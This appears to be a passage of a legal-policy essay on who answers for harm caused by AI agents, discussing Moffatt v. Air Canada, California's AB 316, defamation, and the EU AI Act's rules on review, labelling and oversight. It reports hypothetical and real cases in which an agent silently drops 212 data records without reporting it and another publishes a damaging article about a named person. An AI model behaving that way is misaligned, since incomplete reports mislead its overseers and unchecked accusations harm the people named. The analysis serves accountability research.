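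Tracing is harder to judge because, although the researcher accepted that readers would hold them responsible when they published under their own name, it is less clear what they understood about the agent. They need to know that an agent may drop data without reporting it, but not how the model works.

The researcher spent three hours checking, which could have been enough to review closely every action that changed data or sent something outside. Divided equally among all 400 actions, three hours allows 27 seconds each, which is too short to understand a long script. But most actions only open files or try calculations. If there were 25 that changed data or sent something outside, the researcher could have spent five minutes on each and had 55 minutes left for the rest. They would very likely have found the deletion.

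This depends on the researcher being able to pick out those 25. Line 5 of the overnight log clearly shows that subagent B dropped 212 records. If the log had only repeated "ran a script" 400 times, the researcher would not have known where to look. So the researcher had enough control to deserve some blame for missing line 5, but someone with a worse log or a shorter deadline might not. The developer or the employer often sets those conditions.

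### Liability for what software says

Courts can order someone to pay compensation without deciding whether that person deserves blame. They have also tended to reject the argument that software is responsible for itself.

The best-known example is a small Canadian case from February 2024. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

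According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found five things: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, the airline was negligent in making it, Moffatt relied on it, and this caused a loss. If the charity sued the researcher on the same basis, it could probably show four of the five. The report was misleading, the researcher published it without checking the data cleaning, and the charity relied on it and lost money.

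The hard part of the charity's claim would be showing that the researcher owed it a duty of care. Moffatt was a customer using the airline's own website, whereas the researcher published the report for anyone to read. Common-law courts are reluctant to make writers liable for every reader's financial losses. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), for example, Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to members of the public who bought its shares. The charity would have a much better claim if it had commissioned the report. The result could depend on the relationship between the researcher and the charity, regardless of the agent's role.

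*Moffatt* is also a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with only a superficial analysis of the problem. Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), sees it as a modest extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so it didn't have to decide who pays when a company takes every reasonable precaution and its software still gets something wrong. It also didn't consider an agent that plans its own work for eight hours.

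### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has put part of this principle into law. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts says it took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 316 applies to civil cases against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

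AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The charity would still have to prove its case, usually by showing that the researcher failed to take ordinary care. The researcher could not argue in defence that subagent B dropped the records autonomously. They could still argue that the missing records didn't cause the loss, perhaps because the charity would have funded the same programme anyway.

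Defendants may also still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable. This matters because Matthias's argument rests on knowledge as well as control. AB 316 stops defendants from relying on the machine's autonomy, but they can still argue that nobody could have known what would happen.

The strength of this defence depends on what the defendant needed to foresee. If the defendant only had to foresee that an agent might make some mistake in the data, the defence would rarely succeed, because almost every user could foresee that. If the defendant had to foresee the particular mistake, it could succeed quite often. AB 316 doesn't specify which standard applies, so the answer has to come from the ordinary law of negligence. The overnight researcher would have a weak defence under either standard, because dropping incomplete records is such a familiar step that it is easy to foresee.

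### When an agent publishes an accusation

An agent that writes about real people can also defame them. Defamation usually requires a false statement of fact that damages an identifiable person's reputation and reaches someone else. In the United States, a private individual who sues must generally also show that the defendant was at least negligent, while a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

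The stricter test for public figures can favour an operator who never looks at the agent's work. US courts ask what the defendant actually believed, and someone who hasn't read an article can't know that it is false. Failing to investigate isn't enough on its own to prove recklessness. A public figure would therefore have to argue that letting the agent publish at all was reckless, for instance because the operator knew it invented facts about people. A private individual would have an easier time, since publishing accusations that no human has read looks like a clear case of negligence.

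The article about Scott Shambaugh shows some of the difficulties in assigning responsibility. Calling someone insecure is probably an opinion, which US law protects, but an invented detail presented as fact could be defamatory. A court would also have to decide whether the maintainer of a popular software library is a public figure. The operator's failure to act after learning of the reaction to the article counts against them morally, but US courts generally judge a defendant by what they knew at the time of publication.

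In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over a false accusation generated by ChatGPT, partly because the journalist who received it hadn't believed it. He was the only person who had seen the text, and he didn't publish it. The ruling doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent posts an accusation publicly without its operator's knowledge.

The overnight report accuses nobody, so nobody has to answer for a false accusation. If it had falsely said that a named clinic concealed its missing records, the researcher would have been the publisher of that accusation, and the clinic could have used line 9 of the log to help show that the researcher never checked it.

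### Dividing the bill

More than one person may have to pay, and each has different grounds for resisting.

| Who | Possible reason for liability | Likely defence | The overnight case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Published without taking reasonable care | Owed the reader no duty, or checked as much as anyone reasonably would | The researcher checked 24 findings but not the data cleaning |
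| Operator | Gave the agent too much freedom or ignored signs of trouble | The settings were reasonable and the harm unforeseeable | Also the researcher, who let agents change the data without asking |
| Employer | An employee's negligence at work, or its own poor arrangements | The employee was acting privately | The university, if the report was part of the researcher's job |
| Developer | Sold a defective product or made misleading claims about it | The product worked as described, and the contract left checking to the user | Probably nobody, unless the company had promised that the agent reports every exclusion |

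Employers are generally liable for negligence that their employees commit in the course of their work, so the charity can sue the employer, which has more money than the employee. The employer can't avoid liability by pointing to the employee's signature, though it may still discipline the employee. The law doesn't treat the AI agent as an employee, so a claimant has to find fault in what people or the organisation did.

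Suppose a California jury finds the researcher 60% at fault for the charity's loss, the university 30% for leaving no time for review, and the developer 10% for a log that was hard to search. Subagent B is assigned no share. AB 316 allows this division because defendants may still present evidence that other people or organisations were at fault. That could protect a junior analyst from taking the blame for failures they had little control over, but only if they can show who set the workload, and emails about deadlines may be more useful for that than the agent's log.

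Developers are harder to hold liable for this sort of loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for money that a charity spent on the wrong programme.

### The EU's exception for reviewed text

Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. They don't have to if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Some law enforcement uses are also exempt.

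The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments that took effect in July postponed other parts of the AI Act but did not change the wording of Article 50(4). Text that an AI wrote before August still needs a label if someone publishes it afterwards without review.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a text counts as reviewed only if one or more people with relevant knowledge have deliberately examined its substance and checked its facts. A spell-check doesn't count, nor does automated review, an editorial policy that exists only on paper, or a quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content. If an AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exception for reviewed text no longer applies.

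Breaking the rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The employer would normally pay the fine, because the European Commission doesn't regard employees acting on instructions as separate users of the system. Someone like MJ Rathbun's operator might not be fined at all, since the AI Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use.

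If the overnight report concerns public health, it almost certainly falls under Article 50(4), but the researcher has a reasonable claim to the exception because they know the subject and spent three hours recalculating 24 of the 30 findings. A strict authority might object that the researcher never checked the other six findings or the data cleaning, and the guidelines don't say how much of a text a reviewer has to check. The review was clearly more than a formality, though, so the researcher could probably publish the report without a label, even though it describes the wrong population.

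Article 50(4) also doesn't require anyone to review anything. A website that publishes a thousand unread articles a day complies if it labels them all. The labels are useful because readers can see when nobody has taken on the job of checking, but they don't protect the publisher from a claim for negligence or defamation if the articles are wrong.

Editorial responsibility is easier to check than review, because the guidelines say the publisher should make the name and contact details of the responsible person, role or organisation easy to find. An invented byline can't take on this responsibility. *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) describes "Dr." Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter now presented as an AI research agent. Readers can't hold Bloom to account, so a publisher in the EU could leave the label off her articles only if a real person or company took responsibility for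 them and they had actually been reviewed.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The duty is four months old, so disputes have had little time to reach that court.

### What would prove that someone reviewed the text?

The guidelines set a fairly demanding standard for review, but signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice need to provide very little proof. The code's section on published text, *Labelling deep fakes and AI-generated and manipulated published text* (2026), requires them to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but not to document individual reviews. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

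According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance. A signatory could therefore have a named editor and a sensible written procedure but no evidence that anyone read a particular article. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, but an authority investigating that article might have only the editor's word that someone read it.

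There are good reasons for this leniency. Small publishers can't document everything, and detailed records of a newsroom's work could expose confidential sources. The code also allows publishers to keep fuller records if they wish, and anyone who expects a dispute should do so. Good evidence would show:

- who reviewed the text, and what qualified them to do it
- which claims they checked, and against which sources
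- what they changed, questioned or refused
- when they started and finished
- a fingerprint of the text they approved, which should match the published version.

The fingerprint is the simplest way to show that no AI changed the text after the review. A very short review time can reveal that no real review took place, but a long one can't prove that the reviewer read carefully, and the same is true when people approve an agent's actions.

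The overnight log has most of this. Line 9 identifies the researcher and shows what they recalculated, from which file, and for how long. The log doesn't include a fingerprint of the report, but it shows no agent work after 06:00. If the researcher had asked the agent to rewrite the conclusions at 10:35 and published five minutes later, the earlier review would not have covered the new text.

Such detailed evidence can also be used against the person who keeps it. The same entry that supports the researcher's claim to the exception also shows the charity that the researcher never opened line 5. A researcher worried about being sued might prefer a log that says only "reviewed and approved". Regulators could discourage this by giving less weight to vague records, and courts could do so by treating a missing record as suspicious when a careful publisher would have kept one.

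### Oversight duties that have yet to begin

The AI Act has stricter rules on human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Article 14* requires companies to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and stay aware of automation bias.

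The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If these organisations have reason to think that using a system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Neither article's oversight duties apply yet, so no court can have ruled on a breach of them. The amending regulation postponed the duties but didn't change their wording. Like the logging duties, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. For some of those products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where other EU law gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify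 which ones.

These two articles, like the logging duties, probably wouldn't cover the overnight report even after those dates. Suppose instead that an employer uses the same agent to screen 400 job applicants overnight, rejects those the agent ranks lowest, and asks a junior employee to approve the list at 09:00. Neither article expressly requires anyone to watch the agent overnight. But if the employee has ten minutes, no training and no power to change the list, the employer has not given them the authority and support that Article 26 requires.

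This is the closest the law comes to addressing Elish's crumple zone, because it makes the employer responsible for giving the overseer real control. It doesn't specify how many decisions one person may oversee in a day or how long each should take. Ten minutes for 400 applicants is 1.5 seconds each, which no authority could plausibly accept. At two minutes each, the same list would take more than 13 hours, so the employer would have to hire another reviewer, screen fewer people overnight, or send the rejections the next day.
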